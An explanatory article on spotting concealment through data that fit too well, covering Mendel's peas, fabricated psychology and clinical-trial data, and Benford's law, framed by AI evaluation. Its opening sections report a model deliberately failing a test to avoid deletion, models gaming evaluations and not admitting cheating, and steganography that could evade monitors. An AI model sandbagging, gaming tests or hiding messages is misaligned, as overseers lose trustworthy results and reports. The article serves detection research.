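# Detecting concealment by suspicious regularity: from fraud detection and steganalysis to AI systems

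## What over-regularity is and why hiding can produce it

Data are over-regular when they vary less, or fit expectation more closely, than an honest process would produce. Over-regularity can reveal concealment because people who invent or hide something usually try not to stand out, and some overdo it. Macmillan's *Are the numbers too good to be true?*, a passage from a statistics textbook, gives the example of a student who hands in a lab report with exactly the values the theory predicts. The instructor knows that neither the equipment nor the student's technique is that good, and suspects that the student made the numbers up.

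Most anomaly detection looks for values that stand out, such as a card payment far above a customer's usual spending. Tests for over-regularity are less common. Statisticians use them on suspect research data, auditors on ledgers, and computer scientists on images and network traffic that may carry hidden messages. Researchers have recently begun to try similar tests on large language models, the programs behind chatbots.

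### What an AI system might hide

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation by a system able to do better. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a 2025 case in which OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research gave OpenAI's model o3 a chemistry test along with a hidden note stating that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately failed. Many experiments use a simpler stand-in. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), for example, researchers could train a model to do badly unless the request contained a password, which reproduces the underperformance without any strategic reasoning.

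Steganography is hiding a message inside innocent-looking material so that nobody notices it. Steganalysis is detecting such a message, without necessarily reading it. A language model could in principle pass information to another model through its choice of words in an ordinary-looking answer. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) points to early signs of this ability in current models and warns that a more developed form of it could defeat overseers who rely on reading a model's written reasoning.

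Evaluation gaming is obtaining a test result that misrepresents ability or ordinary behaviour. The term overlaps with sandbagging but also includes results that are too good, from a model that cheats or behaves well only when tested. Some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour to match, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Asking a model whether it gamed a test is unreliable, so evaluators have to examine the pattern of its answers. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

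### Measuring how regular something is

Every test of this kind needs a reference distribution, the spread of results expected from an honest source. In 600 rolls of a fair die, each face should come up about 100 times. A particular face comes up between 91 and 109 times in roughly 70% of such experiments. A face that comes up 150 times is an outlier, an observation unusually far from what is expected under the reference distribution.

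An inlier is an observation suspiciously close to the centre. One value near the average is not suspicious, as O'Reilly notes in its definition, but a record near the average on many variables is unlikely. Suppose a fifth of all patients fall in a narrow middle band on any one measurement. If ten measurements are unrelated, only about one patient in ten million falls in that band on all of them. Real bodily measurements are related, so the true figure is higher, but the principle holds up in practice. A program described in *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trials* identified two patients whose data someone had faked by entering values close to the mean.

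The chi-square statistic sums up how far a whole set of counts departs from expectation. For each category one takes the difference between the observed count O and the expected count E, squares it, divides by E, and adds up the results:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

If the 600 rolls give counts of 110, 92, 105, 88, 101 and 104, chi-square is 3.5. The average for a fair die is 5, one less than the number of faces, so this is an ordinary result. Counts of 100, 100, 100, 100, 60 and 140 give a chi-square of 32, which is far too large for a fair die.

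A p-value turns such a number into the probability that the honest process would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For a chi-square of 32 it is about 6 in a million, and most people would conclude that the die is loaded. "Extreme" usually means "large", but the same calculation works for unusually small values. A fair die gives a chi-square below 0.5 less than 1% of the time.

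Entropy measures how evenly choices are spread. Normalised entropy is −Σ p log p divided by log k, where p is each option's share of the choices and k is the number of options. It runs from 0 (always the same choice) to 1 (all choices equally common). A test-taker who picks A, B, C and D equally often has a normalised entropy of 1, while one who picks A 70% of the time and each other letter 10% of the time has a normalised entropy of about 0.68.

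### Six hundred rolls and a perfect score

Suppose someone reports 600 rolls of a die with exactly 100 of each face. Chi-square is 0, and the probability of this result from a fair die is about 1 in 4 million. That low probability does not by itself show that the report is false.

That would be a mistake, because the ordinary-looking result above (110, 92, 105, 88, 101, 104) is even less probable, at about 1 in 24 million. A hundred of each is the most likely set of counts from a fair die. With enough rolls, any exact outcome is improbable, so improbability alone cannot justify suspicion. Baras makes the same point in *Why Do Certain States Of Affairs Call Out For Explanation?* with two dice rolled ten times each. One gives 1642346124 and the other 5555555555. A fair die produces either sequence with the same tiny probability, yet only the row of fives seems to need explaining.

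Laplace gave the classic explanation of why regularity suggests a cause in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1902 in English). A regular outcome is as likely by chance as any other particular outcome, but it suggests a cause because a cause would produce it much more often than chance would. His example is a row of letters on a table spelling "Constantinople". If no language contained that word, nobody would suspect that a person had arranged the letters. Since the word exists, it is far more probable that someone arranged them than that they landed in that order by chance.

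Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under the rival explanation divided by its probability under the honest one. Suppose one in ten people who invent die rolls would write down 100 for every face. That result is then about 400,000 times as probable if the rolls were invented as if they were real. Even if only one report in a thousand is invented, the odds that this one was invented are about 400 to 1. The counts 110, 92, 105, 88, 101 and 104 give no such ratio, because an inventor has no particular reason to write those six numbers.

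How common invention is to begin with matters as much as the ratio. In one of Baras's numerical examples, the observation is 90% likely under a rival explanation and about 1% likely otherwise, a ratio close to 100. But the rival has a prior probability of only 1 in 1,000, so the original explanation is still 91% likely after the observation. Baras also rejects the rival-hypothesis idea as a general philosophical account of what calls for explanation, and notes that one may reasonably doubt the honest explanation before having a definite alternative in mind. Investigators are often in that position. Such doubt can justify a closer look, but nobody can quantify it without specifying the alternative.

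The same arithmetic applies to witnesses, whose unanimous agreement can become weaker evidence as their number grows. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) models police line-ups in which a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. The model includes a small chance that the line-up is biased, in which case each witness picks the suspect with 90% probability, guilty or not. If one line-up in 10,000 is biased, and the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent beforehand, the probability of guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses. Ten in agreement are weaker evidence than three, because ten witnesses at a fair line-up would all pick a guilty suspect only about once in 700 tries, whereas at a biased one all ten would pick the suspect about a third of the time. If one line-up in a hundred is biased, the probability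 of guilt never reaches 95%, however many witnesses agree.

The model assumes that bias affects either all the witnesses or none, so it overstates the effect when police run some sessions properly. Over-regularity also proves little by itself. Unanimity is evidence that the line-up was biased, but it does not show that the suspect is innocent or whether anyone biased the procedure on purpose.

For AI systems, the honest half of the ratio is often harder to estimate. Sandbagging is underperformance relative to a model's real ability, and *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that this ability may be unknown. Steganalysis of model-written text has a similar problem. According to *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography*, normal reasoning differs so much between models that a reference distribution taken from one may not apply to another.

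### How a hider ends up too regular

Over-regularity takes three forms: results too close to expectation, choices too repetitive, and frequencies too even where genuine data would be uneven. Each form is associated with a typical shortcut.

Results come out too close to expectation when the hider reproduces the average but not the variation. Language models do this even when they aren't concealing anything. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked six models for 1,000 descriptions each of a person in a coat, with heights drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 169 cm and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of 10 cm. The average heights were close to the requested mean, between 171 and 173 cm, but the standard deviations were only 0.9 to 5.6 cm. In a real population with the requested spread, about one person in three would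 be shorter than 159 cm or taller than 179 cm; in the narrowest of the six invented populations, practically nobody was. Statisticians call this underdispersion, a variance smaller than the assumed honest process implies.

A system can know exactly what honest variation looks like and still fail to produce it one answer at a time. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, one choice per request. It chose A all 200 times. When asked in a single request to describe the distribution, it gave 70 and 30. This failure makes over-regularity a plausible sign of concealment in AI systems in particular, with two caveats. The models in these experiments were not concealing anything, so innocent output will show the same narrowness. And the usual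 workaround, according to Zhao and colleagues, is to have the model write code that calls a random-number library, so a hider with access to such a tool can avoid the mistake.

Choices become too repetitive when the hider applies one fixed rule. Models already tend to repeat themselves in this way. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of requests, and for a number from 1 to 10 it gave 7 in 97%. A model that wants to fail a multiple-choice test can likewise favour certain letters and ignore the questions. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that the small model Llama-3-8B, when told to underperform, put nearly 58% of its answers on options E and F. Unlike the perfect die, such answers give a very large chi-square value against a reference distribution in which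 all letters are equally common, so their regularity shows in their low entropy instead.

Frequencies become too even when the hider overwrites structured data with random-looking data. In ordinary English, E makes up about an eighth of all letters and Z about one in a thousand, while in a well-encrypted message all letters are about equally common. Replacing a page of prose with encrypted text in the same alphabet would therefore level the letter counts and raise normalised entropy from roughly 0.9 to nearly 1. A reader would notice that change, but a digital photograph has numerical detail too fine for the eye, and a message written into it can equalise the frequencies of neighbouring pixel values without visible damage. High entropy is the warning sign in this case, whereas low entropy was the sign in the multiple-choice test, so interpreting either value requires knowing what is normal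 for genuine data of that kind.

A hider who samples from the honest distribution itself produces none of the three forms. Rolls copied from another real die have the right average and spread, and no test of their frequencies can distinguish them from the rolls they replace. Fabricators of scientific data can come close to this by drawing on real records. In *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data*, fake tumour samples made by resampling real ones clustered tightly with the real samples, while fakes from a random number generator lay far from them.

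Those random-number fakes are ordinary outliers, and hiding produces outliers often enough that investigators should not look only for regularity. *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables* reports that some people who invent clinical trials make the patient groups too alike, while others make them differ more than random assignment plausibly would. A single manipulated dataset can show both faults. According to *Can I trust this paper?*, people who doctor results tend to remove outliers, which shrinks the variation, and the effects they report may then be unnaturally large.

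Sandbagging can also produce a plain outlier, a score below chance. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows this idea from the tests that neuropsychologists use to catch patients feigning memory loss. On a test with two options per question, someone who knows nothing gets about half the answers right by guessing, while someone who knows the answers and avoids them does worse. Out of 100 questions, pure guessing yields 30 or fewer correct answers only about four times in 100,000, so a score of 30 suggests knowledge. An ordinary search for outliers would find a score this low.

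## Tests for data that fit too well

A lower-tail test flags data when a statistic that measures misfit, such as chi-square, is improbably small. In the best-known example, the statistician Ronald Fisher applied the test to Gregor Mendel's pea-breeding experiments in 1936.

### Fisher and Mendel's peas

Mendel crossed round-seeded peas with wrinkled-seeded ones, then bred from the hybrid offspring. His theory predicts three round seeds for every wrinkled one in the next generation. He counted 5,474 round and 1,850 wrinkled, where an exact 3:1 split would be 5,493 and 1,831. The chi-square is 0.26. With two categories and a fixed total, only one count is free to vary, so the test has one degree of freedom, and honestly reported experiments of this kind have an average chi-square of 1. About 39% of them give 0.26 or lower, so this count is unremarkable by itself.

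Fisher (1936), in *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?*, analyzed all of Mendel's experiments together. Chi-square statistics from independent experiments can be added, along with their degrees of freedom, to give another chi-square statistic. For honestly reported data, this total should on average equal its degrees of freedom, so a slightly too close fit in each experiment adds up to a total far below that average.

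| Mendel's experiments | Degrees of freedom | Chi-square | Chance of a fit at least this close |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trait, 3:1 ratios | 7 | 2.14 | 5% |
| One trait, 2:1 ratios | 8 | 5.17 | 26% |
| Two traits | 8 | 2.81 | 6% |
| Composition of egg and pollen cells | 15 | 3.67 | 0.13% |
| Three traits | 26 | 15.32 | 5% |
| Individual plants, given as examples | 20 | 12.49 | 10% |
| All | 84 | 41.61 | 0.007% |

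The total should have been near 84 but was 41.6. Unaltered data would fit this well about 7 times in 100,000. Pires and Branco (2010), in *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*, checked the calculation by simulating the experiments a million times and got a smaller figure, 2 in 100,000.

Fisher also found that some of the data agreed with a prediction that was slightly wrong. To tell pure-breeding plants from hybrids, Mendel grew ten offspring of each plant and looked for the recessive form (the one that hybrids carry without showing). He expected twice as many hybrids as pure-breeding plants. But a hybrid has a 5.6% chance (0.75 to the tenth power) of producing ten offspring that all look dominant, in which case Mendel would have misclassified it as pure-breeding. Among 600 plants, he should therefore have counted about 222 as pure-breeding. He reported 201, almost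 exactly the 200 that his uncorrected theory predicted. The three-trait experiment showed the same pattern, and Fisher calculated a 1 in 444 chance of a deviation this large toward Mendel's prediction across both experiments. This is a bigger problem for Mendel than a close fit to the correct ratio would be, because sampling error does not systematically move results toward the experimenter's expectations.

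Fisher concluded that someone had falsified most of the data to match Mendel's expectations. He reasoned that people underestimate how often large deviations arise by chance, so invented data usually fit expectations better than real data do. He did not accuse Mendel, and suggested that an assistant "who knew too well what was expected" might have deceived him.

### Innocent explanations for Mendel's fit

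Fisher considered one innocent explanation, that a person who knows the theory may give it the benefit of the doubt when sorting deformed or discoloured seeds. He objected that this could not explain the results that depended on classifying whole plants, or the egg-and-pollen experiments, which fit best of all. The pea geneticist Weeden still favours biased sorting as the explanation. According to Sussmilch, Ross and Reid (2022), in *Mendel*, he found that the fit was closest in traits he considers hard to classify. Weeden also ruled out the idea that pea reproduction is more regular than the theory assumes, because pea counts published by other geneticists since 1927 do not fit unusually well.

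Pires and Branco proposed that Mendel repeated some disappointing experiments and reported the better result. In their model, he repeats an experiment whenever its p-value is below about 0.2, and a total as low as his then occurs about a third of the time. The model shows that selective reporting could produce the pattern without anyone altering a count. It is weaker evidence that Mendel did this, because Pires and Branco chose the threshold to fit his data. Mendel's paper describes one such repetition, after an experiment gave 60:40 where he expected about 67:33. The second attempt gave 65:35, and he published both results. He also mentioned further experiments without giving their counts, but Weeden judged these omissions too small to explain the fit.

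Ellis, Hofer and colleagues (2019) give the most thorough defence in *Mendel's pea crosses*. They argue that Mendel may have scored two traits on the same plants, in which case Fisher should not have added the results as if they were independent. They also dispute the 1-in-444 calculation, because Mendel never stated how many offspring he grew in the three-trait experiment and could have checked many more than ten by judging flower colour from seedlings. This is a good answer for that experiment but less convincing for the first 600 plants, where Mendel gave the number as ten, though the odds there are less extreme, at 1 in 29.

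Ellis and colleagues mainly argue that the chi-squares are not low. Mendel gave four plants as examples of extreme variation, including one with 43 round seeds and 2 wrinkled. An earlier tally left them out and reached 48.9, where 84 was expected. With the four plants included, Ellis and colleagues get between 86 and 91, where 88 is expected. But the four plants alone contribute about 41 of that total, and Mendel had picked them as extremes from more than 500. The expected value assumes random selection, so adding the most deviant plants will raise the total whether or not the other counts are genuine. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer a second analysis without the separate plants, in which the spread of chi-squares does not differ significantly from expectation.

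Pea geneticists still disagree about Mendel's data, although nobody in the dispute doubts his laws. The low chi-squared total is good evidence that the published counts are not a complete and impartial record, but it cannot show whether the cause was falsification, biased sorting or selective reporting.

### The reversed Fisher method

Fisher's chi-square needs a theory that predicts exact proportions. Most published studies have no such theory and report only an average and a standard deviation for each group. A reader can still calculate a p-value for the difference between two groups from these figures. If the groups come from the same population, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Values above 0.95, which mean the groups are unusually alike, therefore turn up 5% of the time, as often as values below 0.05.

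One value above 0.95 is no cause for concern, but several in a row are. Fisher had devised a way of combining p-values to see whether there are too many small ones, and investigators reverse it by replacing each p with 1 − p:

χ² = −2 Σ ln(1 − p)

For k independent comparisons, the result follows a chi-square distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. Because of the reversal, excessive similarity produces a large chi-square, so suspicious values fall in the upper tail.

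Suppose a paper reports five comparisons between groups that should not differ, with p-values of 0.95, 0.97, 0.90, 0.98 and 0.93. Subtracting each from 1 gives 0.05, 0.03, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.07. Multiplying their natural logarithms by −2 gives 5.99, 7.01, 4.61, 7.82 and 5.32, which add up to about 30.8. For honest data, this sum should follow a chi-squared distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, which has an average of 10 and reaches 30.8 or more with a probability of about 0.0006. In a single honest comparison, a p-value of 0.98 or higher, the most extreme of the five, has a probability of 1 in 50.

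*Using statistics to detect potential data fabrication* (2015) reports an early test of such methods. With the threshold set to flag 5% of honest results, the methods flagged 8% of results presumed genuine. In simulations, they caught between about 25% and 100% of fabricated results, depending on how crude the fabrication was. The simulated strategies were guesses, since little was known about how researchers invent data.

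### Groups that resemble one another too closely

A p-value for the difference between averages doesn't help when the averages differ but some other feature of the data is too similar. The psychologist Simonsohn (2012) used simulation for such cases in *Just post it*. An investigator chooses a measure of similarity, generates many artificial versions of the study under generous assumptions, and counts how many are at least as regular as the published one.

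Simonsohn's first case was a paper by Lawrence Sanna and colleagues on whether physical height makes people kinder. In one experiment, participants on a stage, in an orchestra pit or at ground level poured hot sauce for someone else to eat. The average amounts were 39.7, 85.7 and 65.7 grams, yet the standard deviations were 25.1, 24.6 and 25.7. Simonsohn took the standard deviation of these three standard deviations, about 0.54, and divided it by 4.58, the typical error in a standard deviation estimated from 15 people. The result was 12%, whereas genuine samples would usually give a figure much closer to 100%.

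He next simulated the experiment 100,000 times, drawing each group from a population with the same true spread. This assumption favours the accused, because any real difference in spread would make similar standard deviations less likely. Only 1.3% of the simulated experiments had standard deviations as similar as those in the real one. When he combined the paper's three experiments, 15 in 100,000 simulated papers had standard deviations as similar as the real paper's.

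Simonsohn had run the test because the numbers looked odd to him, but anyone who searches a paper for oddities will eventually find one, so he tried the same measure on other work. An earlier paper by Sanna showed the same pattern, with odds below 1 in 58 billion. All 17 sets of groups from Sanna's papers fell below 25% on the measure, compared with 4 of 39 sets from a recent journal issue. The raw data ruled out a reporting error and showed that the ranges were also too similar. In one experiment, the highest and lowest values were exactly 10 apart in all three groups.

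A paper by Dirk Smeesters reported group averages that were too similar. Twelve groups of about 14 people answered 20 general-knowledge questions. The six groups that should have done badly according to the theory averaged between 9.07 and 9.78 correct answers, and the six that should have done well averaged between 11.43 and 12.07. The averages of groups this small should differ more than that by chance, even if their true averages were identical. Only 21 of 100,000 simulations produced such similar results. The individual scores were also too evenly spread, with no score appearing more than three times in any group. This evenness was about as improbable as the similar averages and nearly unrelated to them, so the two are almost separate pieces of evidence. Investigations followed in both cases, and both men resigned.

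The odds that first raised suspicion in these two cases, 15 and 21 in 100,000, are no more extreme than Mendel's, yet *Fake Data* (Simonsohn, 2014) considers the psychologists' guilt beyond reasonable doubt and Mendel's uncertain. Mendel predicted exact ratios, so discarding inconvenient results would have brought his data closer to them. Smeesters needed his low groups to score below his high groups, but gained nothing from having the low groups match one another. He told investigators that he had only dropped some participants, including inattentive ones. Simonsohn replied that this would have made the averages look less alike, because the test measures their differences relative to the spread of the answers, and removing noisy answers reduces that spread. An innocent explanation must therefore fit the particular regularity found, and general sloppiness or a wish for better results may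 predict the opposite.

### The straight lines in Förster's papers

In 2012 an anonymous complaint accused the social psychologist Jens Förster of publishing results that were too linear. In each of his experiments, one group was supposed to score low, one in the middle and one high. The middle group's average was repeatedly almost exactly halfway between the other two. The complaint covered 40 experiments with 2,284 participants in three papers. Its abstract appears in Error Statistics' *Who ya gonna call for statistical Fraudbusting?*

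The test compares two descriptions of the same three averages. One requires them to lie on a straight line, and the other lets each take any value. The second always fits at least as well, and the test divides its advantage by the variance within the groups:

ΔF = (variation explained by separate averages − variation explained by a straight line) / variance within groups

Researchers normally look for a large ΔF as evidence that the true relationship is not a straight line, but the accusers looked for improbably small values. Even if the true averages lie exactly on a line, sampling error should push the observed averages off it, and ΔF then follows a known distribution. The chance of results as linear as Förster's was 1 in 128 million, 1 in 2.35 million and 1 in 179 million for the three papers, and 1 in 508 quintillion (508 followed by 18 zeros) for all three combined.

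In *Fake-Data Colada* (2014), Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn repeated the analysis for the 12 studies in one Förster paper with a simpler measure. They calculated how far the middle group's average was from the midpoint between the low and high groups, as a percentage of the distance between those two groups. For averages of 0, 61 and 100, the result is 11%. Förster's middle groups were 2.3% away on average. With about 20 people per group and effects of the reported size, sampling error should have produced about 15%. None of 100,000 simulations matched the 2.3%, even with answers limited to whole numbers, as in the real data.

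The exact odds are less trustworthy than the general conclusion. In a comment on the Error Statistics post, the statistician Christian Hennig objected that the accusers had chosen the test after noticing the straight lines. Multiplying the probability by a million to allow for other patterns they might have noticed still leaves it at only about 1 in 500 trillion. Hennig added that whole-number answers make perfectly straight lines more common than the theory assumes, which could affect the smallest probabilities most. But the Dutch research-integrity board found that the excess linearity vanished when men and women were analysed separately. An artefact of the answer scale should have appeared in both groups. Instead, deviations among the men repeatedly cancelled those among the women. In *Fraud detection with statistics*, Matuschek (2015) reached results close to the complaint's with a different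 test, and stressed that this test requires several similar experiments.

Discover Magazine's *Explaining The Oddness of Jens Förster's Data* rejects honest mistakes and selective reporting as explanations. Selective reporting makes effects look stronger without bringing them closer to a straight line, and Förster never drew attention to the straight line. The article suggests that someone typed in numbers by hand and unconsciously balanced each high value with a low one, which would keep every group's average too close to its target. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that it happened. The board recommended retracting the 2012 paper. Förster denied wrongdoing and said he could not rule out manipulation by someone else involved in collecting or processing the data.

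### Carlisle's survey of clinical trials

Randomised clinical trials are well suited to large-scale screening. Researchers record characteristics such as age and weight before treatment begins, and the published paper gives the averages for each group in a "baseline table". Because patients are assigned to groups at random, any difference between the groups is due to chance, and the p-values for these differences should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The p-values cluster near 1 if the groups are too alike and near 0 if they differ too much.

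The anaesthetist Carlisle (2017), in *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling*, applied this idea to 5,087 trials from eight journals, using 72,261 averages. He calculated each p-value in three ways and kept whichever was closest to 0.5, a choice that favours the trial. He then combined the values for each trial into one. (Carlisle numbers his p-values in reverse, so that values near 0 indicate groups that are too alike. The ordinary direction applies here.)

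By chance alone, 10% of trials would have a combined p-value within 0.05 of 0 or 1. The actual share was 15.2% among the 5,015 trials that journals had not retracted and 43% among the 72 retracted ones. The excess appeared at both ends of the range and in all eight journals. With a stricter threshold of 1 in 10,000, the method flagged 8 of the 72 retracted trials, 7 of them by Yoshitaka Fujii. It also flagged 82 of the unretracted trials, where chance alone would account for one at most.

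The 82 flagged trials are not necessarily fraudulent. In *Fishing for fakes with Fisher*, the statistician Senn (2017) praised the survey but identified several ways honest trials can fail the test. One is that Carlisle's method of combining p-values treats the measurements in a table as unrelated. Taller patients tend to be heavier, so if chance makes two groups similar in height, they will probably be similar in weight too, and the method counts the same coincidence twice. Carlisle converted each p-value to a z-score, its distance from the centre of a normal distribution, before combining them. For k equally correlated z-scores, ignoring the correlation r inflates the combined score by a factor of √(1 + (k − 1)r). With ten z-scores and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9, so a result that occurs in one in 15 honest trials appears to occur in only one in 500.

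Many trials also deliberately balance their groups, either within each hospital or by steering each new patient to whichever group needs someone of that age or sex. This is good practice, but it makes the groups more alike than they would be under the simple randomisation that the test assumes. Senn's remaining objection is that published trials are a selected sample. Chance imbalances at the start affect whether a trial finds a benefit, and journals prefer trials that find one.

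Other problems come from the form of the data. Bland (2013), in *Do Baseline P-Values Follow a Uniform Distribution in Randomised Trials?*, tested the assumption by simulation. The p-values were evenly spread when the measurements followed a normal distribution, but not when the distribution was lopsided, the measurements were correlated or the characteristics were yes-or-no, even with 1,000 patients in each group. Rounding also causes problems. If a trial has two groups of 40 patients whose ages have a standard deviation of 10 years, and the paper rounds average ages to whole years, the two published averages will be identical in more than one honest trial in six. Identical averages give a p-value of exactly 1, and one such value makes the total in the reversed Fisher formula infinite.

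Carlisle accepted most of this in a reply to Senn. He had listed many of these problems in his paper, and said he could not correct for them without the records of individual patients. He wrote that his aim had been to test a model that might one day detect fabrication, and that most of the disagreement between the model and the data probably came from faults in the model.

The best evidence for the method is that retracted trials failed it far more often than the rest, even though the same objections apply to all the trials. The comparison is partly circular, however, because journals had retracted some of those trials after this kind of calculation showed their data to be improbable. The method also gave 43 unretracted trials a probability below 1 in a million billion. Dividing the z-scores by 1.9 to allow for correlation raises that to about 1 in 50,000, which is still too low for chance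 to explain 43 such trials among 5,015. The data in those papers are very likely wrong, but the errors may be accidental. If a paper mislabels a standard deviation as a standard error (the uncertainty of the average), a reader will calculate a spread ten times too large for a group of 100 patients, and the groups will look far too similar. The opposite mistake makes them look far too different.

A more recent survey, *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables*, suggests that excessive similarity is the smaller part of the problem. It covers 568 trials from a broader range of journals, and 26.2% of the trials had extreme values. Groups were too alike in 7.9% of trials and too different in 18.3%, compared with the 5% expected by chance for each.

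Investigators can avoid many of the objections by replacing the theoretical reference distribution with an observed one. *Data integrity of 14 randomised controlled trials* compares the p-values from the suspect trials with those from a large collection of trials believed to be authentic. Those trials also have correlated measurements, rounded averages and balanced groups, so these features no longer make a trial look suspicious. The method still depends on the collection being free of fabricated trials and similar in design to the suspect ones.

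## Digit tests and Benford's law

Digit tests use the digits of the figures themselves and need neither a predicted ratio nor a comparison between groups. In many genuine datasets, digits occur with predictable frequencies. People who invent numbers rarely think about those frequencies.

Benford's law concerns the leading digit, which is 4 in 4,720 and 3 in 0.0031. The probability that a figure begins with the digit d is

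P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

| Leading digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of figures | 30.1% | 17.6% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 7.9% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 4.6% |

The astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed in 1881 that in books of logarithms, the early pages, which covered numbers beginning with 1, were more worn than the later ones. In 1938 the physicist Frank Benford collected 20,229 figures on rivers, populations, death rates and other subjects, and found that they fitted the law well, as Crone and Green (2025) recount in *Tools of the data detective*, a review of methods for detecting fabricated data.

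### Why small leading digits are common

*On the authenticity of COVID-19 case figures* uses steady growth to explain Benford's law. A town of 100,000 people that grows by 7% a year takes about 10 years to reach 200,000, but only a year and a half to go from 900,000 to a million. Growing from 100,000 to a million takes 34 years, so the population begins with 1 for 30% of that time and with 9 for less than 5%. The same proportions recur as it grows from one million to ten million.

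The general reason is that on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiplications, the stretch from 1 to 2 covers 30.1% of the distance from 1 to 10. Data that spread smoothly over several powers of ten will fall in such stretches about 30.1% of the time. City populations, share prices and company revenues often have this spread because they result from many successive multiplications. Converting dollars to euros does not disturb the pattern, since it only shifts all the figures along the scale by the same distance. (Crone and Green list the law as "not scale invariant", but Benford's is the only distribution of leading digits that survives every change of units.)

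Berger and Hill (2019), in *The Mathematics of Benford's Law*, set out to help researchers judge when to expect the law. Honest data often do not follow it. Adult heights in metres nearly all begin with 1, and the populations of villages with 300 to 999 inhabitants never begin with 1 or 2. Telephone numbers are labels, so their digits do not reflect any quantity. Shops that favour prices such as €9.99 create an excess of 9s. Crone and Green recommend using at least 250 figures that range from 1 to 100,000 and are not heavily rounded, conditions that psychological data seldom meet.

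A wide range does not guarantee that data will fit Benford's law. Prices of $1.99, $19.99 and $199 span two powers of ten, but all begin with 1. William Feller derived the law from a wide spread in his classic probability textbook, but *Fundamental Flaws in Feller's Classical Derivation of Benford's Law* (2010) disputes the derivation. According to *Benford's Law as a Distributional Prior for Post-Training Quantization* (2026), a language model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) stay close to the law in the main layers but violate it in the normalisation layers, where they cluster around a single value such as 0.35.

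### Testing a thousand invented figures

Suppose a clerk invents 1,000 payments between $1 and $100,000 and uses each leading digit about equally often, while the firm's genuine payments follow Benford's law.

| Leading digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected count | 301.0 | 176.1 | 124.9 | 96.9 | 79.2 | 66.9 | 58.0 | 51.2 | 45.8 |
| Invented count | 118 | 114 | 109 | 113 | 108 | 112 | 107 | 111 | 108 |
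| Contribution to chi-square | 111.3 | 21.9 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 10.5 | 30.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 | 84.7 |

The chi-square statistic is 375. With eight degrees of freedom, the statistic for genuine payments would average 8 and exceed 15.5 only 5% of the time. Most of the 375 comes from the missing 1s and the surplus 8s and 9s.

Auditors often prefer the mean absolute deviation (MAD), the average gap between the observed and expected shares:

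MAD = (1/9) Σ |observed share − expected share|

The clerk's MAD is 0.058, or nearly six percentage points per digit. *Benford's Law* (2013), a study of textbook exercises and test banks, lists cut-offs that the accounting researcher Mark Nigrini proposed from experience with real data. A MAD up to 0.006 counts as close conformity, up to 0.012 as acceptable and up to 0.015 as marginal. Anything higher is nonconforming, so the clerk fails by a wide margin.

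For a given deviation from the law, chi-square grows with sample size while the MAD stays the same. Suppose a dataset matches the law except that one percentage point has moved from the 2s to the 1s. The MAD is 0.002 whatever the size of the dataset. Chi-square is 0.9 with 1,000 figures, which is unremarkable, and 90 with 100,000, which decisively rejects the law over a trivial difference. *Benford's Law as a Distributional Prior* reports this problem in language models, which have so many weights that a standard chi-square test rejects the law over negligible deviations.

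Nigrini's fixed cut-offs have the opposite weakness, because small samples stray further from the law by chance. Samples of 250 honest figures have an average MAD of about 0.015, so nearly half of them would count as nonconforming. *Severe testing of Benford's law* (2022) corrects for this by subtracting the MAD expected by chance for the sample size. *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026) describes another measure, from Cano-Rodriguez and colleagues, which estimates what share of nonconforming figures in otherwise conforming data would produce the observed MAD. The choice of test can change the result. In *Investigating and preventing scientific misconduct using Benford's Law*, a chi-square test with one degree of freedom flagged data with known problems, while the version with eight or nine degrees of freedom missed them and may have falsely flagged another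 article.

### When a Benford violation is over-regularity

A large chi-square or MAD shows that the digits deviate from the reference distribution, which makes the dataset an outlier, but it does not show that the data are too regular. For example, if an employee who can approve payments up to $5,000 writes many fraudulent cheques just below that limit, the amounts violate Benford's law because their first digits are more lopsided than expected, with far too many 4s.

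A different calculation is needed to show that the clerk's invented digits are too even. Their normalised entropy is 0.9998, compared with 0.91 for Benford's distribution. They are also more even than expected from a source that gives all nine digits the same probability. With an expected count of 111.1 for each digit, chi-square is only 0.91, and such a source would produce a value that low about one time in 800.

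Digits can also fit Benford's law too closely. A better-informed clerk fabricating 1,000 figures might look up the law and write 301 beginning with 1, 176 with 2, 125 with 3 and so on. The resulting MAD is 0.0001, which falls within Nigrini's top grade, although the MAD for 1,000 honest figures would average about 0.007. Standard Benford screening flags only large deviations, so it would pass this dataset. Detecting the fabrication takes a lower-tail test, which flags deviations that are too small, like the one Fisher applied to Mendel's pea data.

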